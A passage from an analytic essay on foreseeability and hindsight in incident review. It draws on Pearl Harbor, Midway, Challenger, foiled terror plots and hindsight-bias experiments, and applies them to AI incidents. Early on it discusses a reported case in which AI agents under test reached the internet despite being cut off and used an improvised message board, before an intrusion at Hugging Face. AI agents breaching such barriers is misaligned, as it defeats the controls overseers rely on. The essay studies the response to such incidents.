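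Easterly's concession about drastic action limits what her examples can prove. If only some warnings deserve a drastic response, officials need a way to tell which ones, and they cannot get that from a list of disasters. Her examples better support inexpensive measures, which can be worthwhile even if most warnings are not followed by a disaster.

### When the warning is itself a failure

The missing false alarms matter less when the warning is a minor instance of the harm. A company that cuts its agents off from the internet has already decided that they should not have access. When one gets online anyway, the barrier has failed, and the company has a reason to respond even if it doesn't know how often such failures lead to worse harm or what the agent will do next.

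Mowshowitz applies this reasoning to OpenAI. The company has acknowledged that as early as late May, weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet. Mowshowitz accepts that people can fail to notice things, but argues that nobody who had seen this conduct could reasonably dismiss it. He suspects that the staff judged it by its slight consequences and so overlooked how badly something must have gone wrong for it to happen at all.

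His argument does not require anyone at OpenAI to have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face, and it does not show that anyone could have. It applies most directly to the people who saw the messages. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board when testing resumed in July. Bazerman and Watkins's definition of a predictable surprise requires leaders to be aware, so on a strict reading this was not one. It looks more like the organisational failure they describe, in which one part of an organisation has the information and another makes the decision.

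It is harder to say how much the company should have done. An agent getting online is reason enough to close the route it used and find out how it happened. Shutting down the model is a much more drastic step that needs a stronger reason, and Mowshowitz agrees that it will not always be necessary. To decide whether it is, a company has to estimate what its agents are likely to do next, which requires knowing how often earlier breakouts led to anything worse.

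## The view that specific information or willingness to act was missing

Wohlstetter thought the Americans held the evidence they needed before Pearl Harbor but could not pick it out from the noise. People who say the warning signs were obvious also think the evidence was there. Several scholars doubt this assumption. Some argue that nobody had collected the decisive information, and others argue that even good information is useless if the people in charge won't believe it.

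### Whether there was anything to find

David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, rejected Wohlstetter's claim that the Americans failed to foresee the attack "not for want of the relevant materials." In *Why Weren't We Warned?*, a 1991 article on HistoryNet, he argued that there were no true signals hidden in the noise. Japan never told its ambassadors or consuls about the plan, and it never radioed the strike force any message that mentioned Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers could have read every diplomatic message without learning the target.

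The Americans were much worse at reading the Japanese navy's operational code, JN-25, than Japan's diplomatic messages. Japan had introduced a new version of JN-25 in December 1940, and a year later the Americans could understand only 10 to 15% of each message. Kahn thinks success with the diplomatic messages made this gap harder to notice, because officials who read another country's secrets every day come to believe they are getting all of them.

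If anything, the reports on ships in harbour pointed away from Hawaii. Between 1 August and 6 December the Americans decoded 59 such messages about the Philippines and only 20 about Hawaii. In one message that does stand out, Tokyo asked its Honolulu consulate to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report on the ships in each. Kahn says it looks like preparation for a raid only in hindsight, and that officers at the time saw it as thoroughness or a way to shorten the reports. But in a 1982 review for The New York Review of Books, he wrote that Washington was wrong not to tell Admiral Kimmel about it.

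In the same review, Kahn called Pearl Harbor a failure "not of analysis, but of collection". He argued that the United States could have predicted the attack only if it had placed spies in Japanese government offices years earlier, flown regularly over the Japanese fleet and put listening posts on ships near Japan.

However, the Americans had intercepted some naval messages that they couldn't read until after the attack. Fred Parker, a retired intelligence analyst, later went through them. None mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, but Parker thinks they pointed clearly to one, partly because they placed an oil tanker on what became the strike force's route home. Kahn dismisses this too as hindsight. If Parker is right, a larger codebreaking staff might have helped even without new spies.

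The silence of the Japanese carriers is also a problem for Kahn. Their signals had vanished from the radio traffic in February and July 1941, and each time American analysts guessed, correctly, that the ships were near Japan. They made the same guess in December. Blum and Paté-Cornell think the silence was informative, and they add that even a fairly low probability of attack could have been worth reporting because the consequences would be so severe. Kahn uses "true signals" to mean clear indications of the attack, and he is probably right that there were none. But much weaker evidence can still change the odds enough to justify a precaution.

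### Midway as a comparison

In *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise* (1987), the political scientist Ariel Levite compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American carriers ambushed and defeated a Japanese fleet. By then codebreakers in Hawaii could read some of the JN-25 messages, as the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* explains. They knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF" and suspected that this was Midway Island. To check, they had the garrison there send an unencoded radio message saying that it was short of fresh water. They soon intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water.

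According to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025), Japanese carriers were detected north-west of the island nine days after the intelligence officer's forecast. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had replaced Kimmel, had just enough time to repair a damaged carrier and assemble a force of three carriers.

Levite concluded that the quality of the information made the difference between Pearl Harbor and Midway. American officers at Midway also had to deal with noise, rivalry and mistaken expectations, but these did not stop them once they had good evidence. If he is right, sorting the evidence better in 1941 would have achieved little.

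Richard Betts (1989), in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy*, objected that Pearl Harbor and Midway were poorly matched cases. The United States was already at war by Midway, so nobody had to convince Nimitz that Japan would attack. Betts also thought Pearl Harbor was unusual, because the victims of many other surprise attacks had good information but did not act on it. Levite published a reply in the same journal.

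Betts's first objection is serious. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) emphasises that an analyst had persuaded Nimitz to trust his work, and such trust was easier to win after a disaster. So both the information and the willingness to believe it had improved between the two battles, and comparing only two cases can't show how much each improvement mattered.

### Why Betts thinks some failures are inevitable

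Betts had already argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that reorganising intelligence agencies cannot prevent all failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is uncertain and reforms decay. Many proposed remedies also create new problems. If analysts must always report the worst case, for example, they will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and leaders will take the next warning less seriously.

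In 1973, Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May than in October. None came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility. When he correctly expected Egypt and Syria to attack in October, he could not persuade his colleagues.

The opposite habit, dismissing every warning, can produce an impressive record. Betts cites a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war, and was "only wrong twice".

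Betts blames leaders more than analysts. A Spanish-language review of his book *Surprise Attack* (1982) summarises the evidence that victims of surprise always had some warning. France in 1940 did not know how Germany would attack, the Soviet Union in 1941 did not know when, and the United States did not know where Japan would. Leaders' disbelief did more damage than the lack of warning. Betts held the same view in a 2007 book, quoted in the CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*: "Failures occur more often at the consuming than the producing end of intelligence."

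*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* reports a similar finding about the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In each case American intelligence produced a clear warning, but the president and defence leaders were pursuing other policies and largely failed to recognise it.

Betts agrees with Wohlstetter that uncertainty will never disappear, but he gives more weight than she does to leaders' unwillingness to listen. His argument that intelligence failures are inevitable implies that some warnings will fail whatever anyone does, but a leader who dismissed a sound estimate may still have made an avoidable mistake.

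It is also hard to prove that a warning has worked. If a country mobilises in time, its enemy may call off the attack, and the people who predicted it will seem to have been wrong.

### What foiled attacks add

After a surprise attack, investigators always discover that some intelligence about it was available. The political scientist James Wirtz calls this the "first law of intelligence failure". Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, quotes the phrase in the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*. He argues that studying only successful attacks can't show what prevents attacks, so he looked for ones that had failed.

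*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) collected 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets since 1987. Police, intelligence agencies or others had stopped 128 of them, including 89 planned or aimed mainly at targets inside the United States. Tips from the public, informants or undercover agents helped stop 66 of those 89, and intercepted communications helped stop 11. Analysts rarely uncovered a plot by piecing together scattered clues.

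In one typical case, a group of men planning to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey brought a video of their training to a shop to be copied. An employee saw the men on the video firing what looked like automatic rifles. He wasn't sure the threat was real, but he told the police the next day. The FBI then placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months, until the men tried to buy machine guns. The first tip was ambiguous, and investigators got specific information by gathering more evidence.

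In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Dahl extended the argument to military attacks. He found that prevention requires precise information about a particular attack and decision-makers willing to act on it. He rejects the ideas that noise hides the important warnings and that officials fail mainly because they don't connect the evidence they have. According to a review from Air University Press, he thinks the Americans at Pearl Harbor lacked precise information and responded poorly to what they had.

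Dahl's best evidence on willingness comes from New York in 1993. The FBI and other agencies failed to prevent the World Trade Center bombing in February, but a few months later they stopped a plot to bomb the United Nations headquarters and two road tunnels. Dahl argues that the first attack made investigators look for similar groups and made senior officials more willing to listen. The agencies had not been reorganised in between, so a new structure can't explain the improvement.

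Foiled attacks provide a comparison that the AI incident databases lack. If confusing evidence and poor communication preceded both foiled and successful attacks, they would not explain why some succeeded and others failed. But Dahl's 2011 study, as he admits, has the reverse problem: it includes only unsuccessful plots, so it can't show whether informants were just as common in successful ones. A later project, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*, compares failed, foiled, completed and successful attacks, including 121 plots in the United States.

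Some of the foiled plots may never have become attacks. Dahl includes the case of six men from Lackawanna, New York, who had trained at an al-Qaeda camp in 2001. The FBI arrested them the next year, after one sent an email about a "very huge" meal. Investigators found no firm evidence that the men intended an attack. Counting their arrest as a success for precise warning may therefore treat a false alarm as a prevented attack.

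Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they conclude, from the fact that an attack was stopped, that the information must have been specific enough and the leaders receptive enough. To avoid this, they have to judge the information from records made before the outcome.

### How repeated safe outcomes can make a fault seem normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why NASA had kept flying after earlier missions came back with damaged rings.

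Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and that the rules had let them accept more and more damage. She had at first suspected them of knowingly breaking the rules to keep to the schedule. The design did not allow for any erosion of the rings. When engineers first found some, in 1981, they investigated and decided there was still a margin of safety. They considered later damage within that margin acceptable, and when worse damage appeared, they did more analysis and accepted that too. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

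She described the signals as mixed, weak or routine when they arrived. They were mixed because undamaged flights followed damaged ones. The link with cold weather was weak because engineers had seen serious damage after one very cold launch but also some damage after a warm one. By 1985 ring damage was common enough to be routine.

On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The engineers had focused on flights with ring damage, which had occurred at both low and high temperatures. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights and found a much clearer pattern. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below had ring damage, compared with three of the 20 flights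 at 66°F (19°C) or above. NASA already had these data, so Kahn's explanation does not fit this case.

Vaughan agrees with Wohlstetter that the signs looked different before the disaster, but noise is only part of her explanation. The engineers noticed the damage, measured it and discussed it in formal reviews. They misjudged it because they had an accepted explanation for it and every earlier shuttle had returned safely.

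Her account also complicates Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a company should respond as soon as its AI agents do something they should not be able to do. NASA did respond to the first damaged ring, but with a study that concluded it was safe to continue.

This differs from concealment, in which people know about a danger and hide it, and from neglecting required checks. NASA's files recorded the damage and the reasons for accepting it. But an organisation can follow its procedures carefully and still be negligent if the procedures are bad. Not everyone thought the damage was harmless, either, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a July 1985 memo that a failed joint could kill the crew. Vaughan's account is more convincing as an explanation of why people gradually accepted the damage over several years than as a defence of the managers who overruled the engineers that night.

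### Questions for an AI incident

To apply Kahn's and Levite's argument to AI, an investigator should ask whether anyone measured the deciding fact. For a taxi that drives into floodwater, this fact might be the depth of the water ahead. If nobody measured it, the company did not overlook a clear sign, though it may still be at fault for not looking. Investigators should also look for logs the company stored but nobody read, like the naval messages the Americans had intercepted but not decoded.

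Dahl's work raises the question of whether the information was specific enough for the decision at hand. An engineer can't work out which test to stop from a report that AI agents sometimes ignore restrictions. If the report is that one agent has bypassed a particular restriction, the engineer has something to fix that day, even if nobody can predict what the agent would have done next. A vague report may still justify a closer look, as the shop employee's did.

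An investigator should then find out who received the information and whether they had the authority to act. Proctor (2024) treats monitoring a threat and delivering a persuasive warning to people with that authority as separate tasks. If the warning never reached them, the company has a communication problem, and if they read it and dismissed it, Betts's explanation fits better. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, likewise recommends judging the analysis, the communication and the leaders' response separately, since an organisation can do well at one and badly at another.

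Vaughan's study suggests asking whether earlier harmless cases had made the fault seem normal. The best evidence would be successive versions of the company's safety limits, along with the reasons for each change. These would help show whether engineers relaxed a limit after learning from tests why the fault was harmless, or only because nothing bad had happened yet, which may just have been luck.

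## How much knowing the outcome changes judgement

Anyone who investigates an incident already knows how it ended. David Kahn dismissed Fred Parker's interpretation of the Japanese naval messages as hindsight, while Bazerman and Watkins suspected that politicians would use hindsight as an excuse. Measuring how much the outcome changes people's judgement helps in assessing such disputes. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began measuring this effect as a doctoral student in Jerusalem in the 1970s. He later wrote in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor had strongly influenced the work.

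### An obscure war with four endings

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) describes giving students a 150-word account of a war that few of them would have known. In the account, British forces in India set out in 1814 to stop raids by the Gurkhas of Nepal. There were only about 12,000 Gurkhas, but they were brave and knew the mountains, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains.

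One group of students read only this account. Four other groups also read a sentence giving the result, which was different for each group: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. All five groups then used the account to estimate how likely each of the four results had been.

Students who did not know the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning, on average, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. False endings also raised the estimates. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who did not know the result.

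Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students thought a result more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Only 2.1% of the students who had read a result called it certain.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after serious setbacks. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for importance, compared with 4.3 among those who did not know the result. Wohlstetter had described a similar effect at Pearl Harbor, where the attack made the ship reports from Honolulu stand out from those about other ports.

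Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the result. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. Another 94 guessed the answers of students who did not know the result, and they overestimated by 8.7 points. This last task is the closest to an investigator's job of working out what somebody else could have expected.

But the results varied a lot. When students tried to ignore the reported ending of the Gurkha war, their estimates for it rose by only about one point on average, and fell for two of the four endings. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except chance.

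### Misremembered forecasts

In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Beyth tested whether people also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of 15 possible results of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten.

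For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The share was 67% when the two questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which is hardly better than chance.

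As a result, students forgot how often the trips had surprised them. They reported that about 10% of the events they had called impossible had taken place. But of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance, very few had happened.

An engineer who sincerely remembers expecting an accident may therefore be wrong, and the error may grow during a long inquiry. A dated message is much better evidence of what the engineer thought beforehand.

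### Blame after a flood

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether hindsight could change a legal verdict. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. In winter, ice or loose boats might get caught under the bridge and cause a flood. A flood would cause about $1 million of damage, and the city could prevent it by paying an operator $100,000 a year to watch the river and raise the bridge.

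American courts often judge such decisions by Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a defendant is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. Here, the operator was worth hiring if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

Some students acted as a planning committee before any flood, and only 6 of 25 (24%) chose to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors after a flood in the bridge's first winter had damaged a bakery. Although the judge told them to consider only the information the city had when it decided, 29 of 51 (57%) held the city liable.

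The groups were small, so the size of this gap is uncertain: a rough calculation from the published figures gives a range of about 11 to 54 percentage points. The 10% cutoff may also have made the gap larger, since 5% and 15% were popular estimates and a juror who moved from one to the other would reverse their verdict. Kamin and Rachlinski add that the committee members may have been the ones who were wrong, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened.

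### How large the effect usually is

A 1991 meta-analysis of earlier studies found that knowing the outcome had a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give a higher estimate than one who doesn't about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 if knowing made no difference. Depending on the task, it estimated that the bias might change nobody's decision, or at most the decisions of 7 to 27% of people.

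Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*) used 890 participants to repeat the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending. They found a larger effect than the meta-analysis average, equivalent to about 66 times in 100. Seda and colleagues (2025, *Hindsight Bias*) registered their plan in advance and repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians. They found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and those who did not, and their combined estimate is equivalent to only about 53 times in 100.

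FORRT's catalogue of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication and two failures. The two failures may not be independent, since both also studied depressive symptoms and their summaries share an almost identical sentence. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 papers on the subject, covering many other tasks, so these failures do not overturn the field. But they are a good reason not to assume that everyone who looks back at an incident exaggerates by ten points.

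Expertise does not reliably reduce hindsight bias either. The 1991 meta-analysis found less bias among experts, but Roese and Vohs report that a larger one in 2004 found no relationship between expertise and bias.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components, which experiments can partly separate. Suppose an engineer at a driverless-taxi company puts the chance of a car entering floodwater this year at 5%, and then one does. If she later remembers saying 20%, her memory is distorted. If she decides that the accident was bound to happen with those cars in that weather, she has a sense of inevitability. If she thinks she could have predicted it, she has a sense of foreseeability.

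An outcome seems more inevitable and predictable once people have a good explanation for it. This can happen even with a surprising outcome, if the explanation removes the surprise. An incident report that traces a neat chain of causes may therefore make the accident look more predictable than it was, even if every link is correct.

How foreseeable an event seems also depends on who is looking back. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who had control over a bad outcome protect their self-esteem by claiming they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders protect theirs by claiming they knew it would happen. If so, a company's staff will tend to underestimate how predictable an incident was, and outside commentators will tend to overestimate it.

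### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. It differs from hindsight bias because it can occur even when everyone agrees on the risk.

In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed that knowing the outcome changes how people judge a decision. They used a story about a heart operation, which *Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated with more than 2,000 people. A surgeon operates on a 55-year-old man to relieve his chest pain and add about five years to his life expectancy. The man recovers in one version and dies in the other. On a scale from -3 (a very bad decision) to 3 (an excellent one), people rated the decision 1.66 on average when he recovered and 0.88 when he died.

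The story gave the operation's death rate, so nobody had to estimate it. The rate was 2% in the version where the patient died and 8% in the version where the patient survived, which should have made the decision in the first version look better. On average, people rated both decisions more right than wrong, but they rated the one that ended in death lower.

Hindsight bias would make someone reviewing an AI incident overestimate how clearly the evidence pointed to the harm. Outcome bias could also lead them to blame the company for accepting a risk that was reasonable at the time. Correcting their estimate of the risk would not remove this second error.

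### When the outcome is a good reason to think again

The main objection to calling all this bias is that outcomes are evidence. If a bridge collapses under a light load, engineers should conclude that it was weaker than they had thought.

Fischhoff and Beyth accept this and illustrate it with an urn containing an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone who has drawn two of each, putting each one back, should think the next is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is blue, the urn probably contains more blue balls than red, so the chance of drawing blue was probably above 50% all along. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the best estimate of that chance is now about 57%.

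Similar reasoning could have changed some verdicts about the drawbridge. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 4% or 14%, which averages 9%. A flood in the first winter is 3.5 times as likely if the chance is 14%, so the juror should raise the average to about 12%, which is enough to justify hiring the operator. This is a sensible estimate of the danger, but it does not answer the judge's question, because the city had no flood to learn from when it made its decision.

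Fischhoff's basic experiment cannot separate learning from bias. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won had no reason to doubt it, and they could reasonably infer that the Gurkhas had been stronger than the account suggested. The false endings show that being told the outcome changed the students' estimates, but not that the change was a mistake.

His other experiments are better tests because they have a right answer. A student may learn something from hearing of a Gurkha victory, but students who never heard of it could not have learned from it, so it is a mistake to overestimate how likely they thought it was. The study of Nixon's trips is an even clearer test, because the right answer is what each student had written on the original questionnaire.

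Even these mistakes may be a side effect of useful learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which people learned some facts about a subject and then misremembered their old estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. They also made better estimates about things they had not yet seen. People who have learned more about a subject may find it hard to remember how little they knew before.

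Roese and Vohs therefore think it matters what people use the knowledge for. A doctor should use today's X-ray to treat a patient, but should not assume that a colleague could have seen the tumour on an earlier X-ray that looked normal. Likewise, engineers should use everything they have learned from an AI incident to repair the system, even if it would be unfair to judge the people who built it by much of that knowledge.

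An outcome is sometimes fair evidence about those people too. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, argues that courts have failed to consider systematically when a result is evidence of the quality of a decision. Careless companies presumably have more accidents than careful ones, so an accident is some reason to suspect carelessness. That reason is weaker the more often careful companies have the same kind of accident.

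### Why warnings do little

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), which looks back on Fischhoff's 1975 paper, concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier studies in which asking people to try harder or paying them for unbiased answers did not help either.

The likely reason is that people absorb an outcome into everything they know about an event, often without noticing. People warned about this effect learn that their estimate may be too high, but not by how much, and they cannot recover their earlier state of mind. Someone who has seen the answer to a riddle has the same difficulty judging how hard it was.

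Considering other outcomes helps more, if people do it properly. In a 1988 study that Roese and Vohs describe, doctors read about a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some.

Kamin and Rachlinski tried a weaker version in half of their mock trials. The judge reminded jurors that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. Of these jurors, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who did not hear the advice. Jurors had to explain their verdicts in writing but did not have to list other possible outcomes, so they may not have followed the advice.

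Imagining other outcomes can also backfire. People who struggle to list ten ways an accident might not have happened may take the difficulty as a sign that it was inevitable, so Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three. A reviewer who thinks "if only they had tested the car in deep water" has imagined a different outcome but has also found a satisfying explanation for the real one, which can strengthen hindsight bias.

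Hiding the outcome from reviewers would avoid the problem. Legal scholars have suggested splitting trials so that jurors assess a defendant's care before they hear about the accident, but jurors would guess that something had gone wrong. An AI company might find it easier to hide the outcome. It could give outside engineers the test logs from before an incident, mixed with logs from harmless cases, and ask them what they expected to happen next.

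### Judgements about AI

Courts will have to decide what the makers and users of AI systems could have foreseen. Abungu (2026) proposes simpler rules that favour plaintiffs more when courts decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care. Under this proposal, courts would still examine the facts closely to decide whether the defendant was careless. The mock jurors in the drawbridge experiment also had to decide whether a defendant was careless, and knowing about the flood probably influenced their answers.

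No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured hindsight bias about an AI failure directly, by comparing people who knew about the failure with people who did not. *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025) comes nearest, with an experiment on outcome bias. One participant delegated a risky investment to another, who could make the choice alone or leave it to an algorithm. The first participant then rewarded or punished the second, sometimes knowing how the investment had turned out. The investment's outcome strongly influenced the rewards and punishments, whether a person or an algorithm had made the choice.

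Other experiments examine blame for AI without testing the effect of knowing the outcome. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that people rated foresight somewhat higher for an AI than for a human (63 versus 55) but blamed the two about equally. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) had 199 mock jurors divide fault among the victim, the user and the company that deployed an AI system, under different liability rules.

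*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarises a study in which potential jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a diagnosis. They were more inclined to find the radiologist liable if an AI system had flagged the problem, and less inclined if they saw data on the system's accuracy. Jurors can thus treat an AI's warning as evidence against the person who overruled it, but information about the AI's errors may make that person's decision easier to understand.

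### What the effect can explain

Hindsight bias can explain why people find an incident somewhat more predictable after it happens than they would have before. It does not show that any particular incident was unpredictable. In Fischhoff's first experiment, knowing a result roughly doubled the odds that students gave it. If a reviewer now thinks an accident had a 90% chance of happening, halving those odds from 9:1 to 4.5:1 still leaves a chance of about 82%.

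In the drawbridge experiment, too, hindsight may have produced the majority against the city, but a quarter of the committee members wanted to hire the operator before there had been any flood. If the jurors were similar people, roughly four in ten of those who blamed the city would have wanted the precaution without knowing about the flood.

Knowing the outcome may distort judgement more after a real incident than in these experiments. Everyone in Fischhoff's study read the same short account, whatever outcome they were given. After a real incident, investigators also use the outcome to decide which documents to look for, so they may read every message about the fault that caused the harm and none about the faults that turned out not to matter. That selection would make the warning seem clearer than it was at the time, even to an unbiased reader.

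In Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment*, Maria Konnikova used Fischhoff's findings to caution critics of the FBI after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013. Her caution is reasonable, and she accepts that the agencies made mistakes. But Fischhoff's experiments can't show what the FBI knew. A critic can exaggerate how clear a warning was and still be right that it was clear enough to act on, so resolving the dispute requires the FBI's own records from before the attack.

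## How often the same signs appear without harm

Even a reviewer with no hindsight bias can overrate a warning sign by looking only at cases that ended badly. The reviewer also needs to know how often the same sign appeared without harm. This matters most for rare harms such as mass shootings, because even a very good warning sign will appear mostly in people who never hurt anyone.

### Why a good sign can be a poor predictor

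A sign's hit rate is the share of harms it preceded. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it appeared. Incident databases leave out most harmless cases.

Someone deciding whether to act needs the predictive value, which is how often cases with the sign end in harm. This depends partly on the base rate, which is how often the harm occurs across all cases, with or without the sign. Most burglars who work at night carry a torch, but a person carrying a torch at night is probably walking a dog, because dog walkers far outnumber burglars.

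A hypothetical chatbot has 10 million users, 10 of whom will commit serious violence in the coming year. A certain pattern of messages appears in the chats of 8 of those 10 and 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Showed the sign | Did not show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will commit violence | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Will not | about 10,000 | about 9,989,990 | 9,999,990 |
| Total | about 10,008 | about 9,989,992 | 10,000,000 |

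Before the attacks, an employee would have had a list of about 10,008 people who had shown the sign, of whom 8, or about 1 in 1,250, were going to attack. An investigator who found afterward that 8 of the 10 attackers had shown the sign might conclude that the company had ignored an obvious warning.

Both figures are correct and count the same 8 people. The investigator divides 8 by the number of attackers, while the employee divides it by the number of people who showed the sign. The employee can't do the investigator's calculation because nobody knows yet who the attackers are.

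Bayes's rule, a basic result in probability theory, connects the two figures. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4:

odds of harm after seeing the sign = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

In the example, the odds that a given user will attack start at about 1 to 1 million. Dividing the 80% hit rate by the 0.1% false-alarm rate gives 800, so the sign multiplies those odds by 800, to 1 to 1,250. The sign is excellent evidence, but any particular flagged user is still very unlikely to attack.

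Raising the hit rate would barely help. If all 10 attackers showed the sign, the predictive value would rise only to 0.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise the predictive value to about 0.8%. For a flagged user to have an even chance of being an attacker, the sign could appear in only 8 of the nearly 10 million harmless users.

The ship reports from Honolulu in 1941 were weak evidence because they were about as likely to appear whether or not an attack was coming, so they barely changed the odds of one. Harmless cases can also make a warning look stronger. The link between cold weather and damaged O-rings on the space shuttle looked stronger when the flights without damage were included.

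### Choosing cases because they ended badly

The pattern of messages in the invented example was real evidence, but investigators could easily overrate it. Looking only at disasters can also produce apparent warnings where there was nothing to detect, as Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, a paper on the sudden collapse of natural systems such as fisheries and coral reefs.

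The name of the fallacy comes from criminal trials. In *People v. Collins*, an expert for the prosecution put the chance that a random person would match the victim's description at less than 1 in 12 million, and the lower courts convicted. California's supreme court reversed the decision in 1968. The chance that an innocent person would match the description may be tiny, but that is different from the chance that a person who matches it is innocent, because several people in a city of millions might match.

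Ecologists proposed two signs that a system is nearing a tipping point. As it gets closer, it should recover more slowly from small disturbances, so its measurements should vary more (rising variance) and each one should be more like the one before (rising autocorrelation). Researchers often tested these signs on past collapses, including sudden changes in the ancient climate. But some of those collapses may have happened by chance, in systems that were not approaching a tipping point.

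To study collapses caused by chance, Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population with random births and deaths. With the values they chose, the population hovers around 500, but if it falls below about 250, deaths outnumber births and it tends to die out. They kept the conditions constant, so there was no approaching tipping point for warning signs to reveal. The population still collapsed in 266 runs. The paper gives the total number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another, but only 20,000 fits its statement that about 1% collapsed.

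They then took 500 measurements from before each collapse and calculated the variance and autocorrelation in a window that moved along the series. To see whether these were rising, they used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of points in a series. It is 1 if the later value is always higher and -1 if it is always lower.

The warning signs rose more often before the collapses than in a random sample of all the runs. Many collapsed populations had much higher tau values than otherwise identical populations that survived. A researcher who studied only the collapses would have concluded that the signs worked.

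The populations showed these signs because they collapsed by chance. A population that keeps drifting back towards 500 can reach 250 only through a rapid series of chance declines. During that series, each measurement is close to the last one and far from the average, which raises both autocorrelation and variance, so the first of the declines that ended in collapse also produced the apparent warning.

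These populations did collapse, but Boettiger and Hastings argue that the signs were still misleading. In their view, a collapse was unlikely at the time of the forecast because the population was still tending to return to its normal size. A follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), found that any large chance deviation can mislead in the same way, even if no collapse follows. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show such signs and never have a sudden transition.

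People could make a similar mistake with AI incidents. Suppose weekly complaints about a chatbot drift up and down at random, and journalists investigate whenever the number passes 100. They will usually find that complaints had been climbing for weeks, even if nothing about the chatbot had changed.

Boettiger and Hastings also tried a method that looks for the specific pattern of a system approaching a tipping point, and it gave no false alarms in the 266 collapses. They warn that this method may still be vulnerable to the fallacy. It is safer to run an experiment on many copies of a system, so that researchers see the copies that survive as well as those that collapse.

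### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

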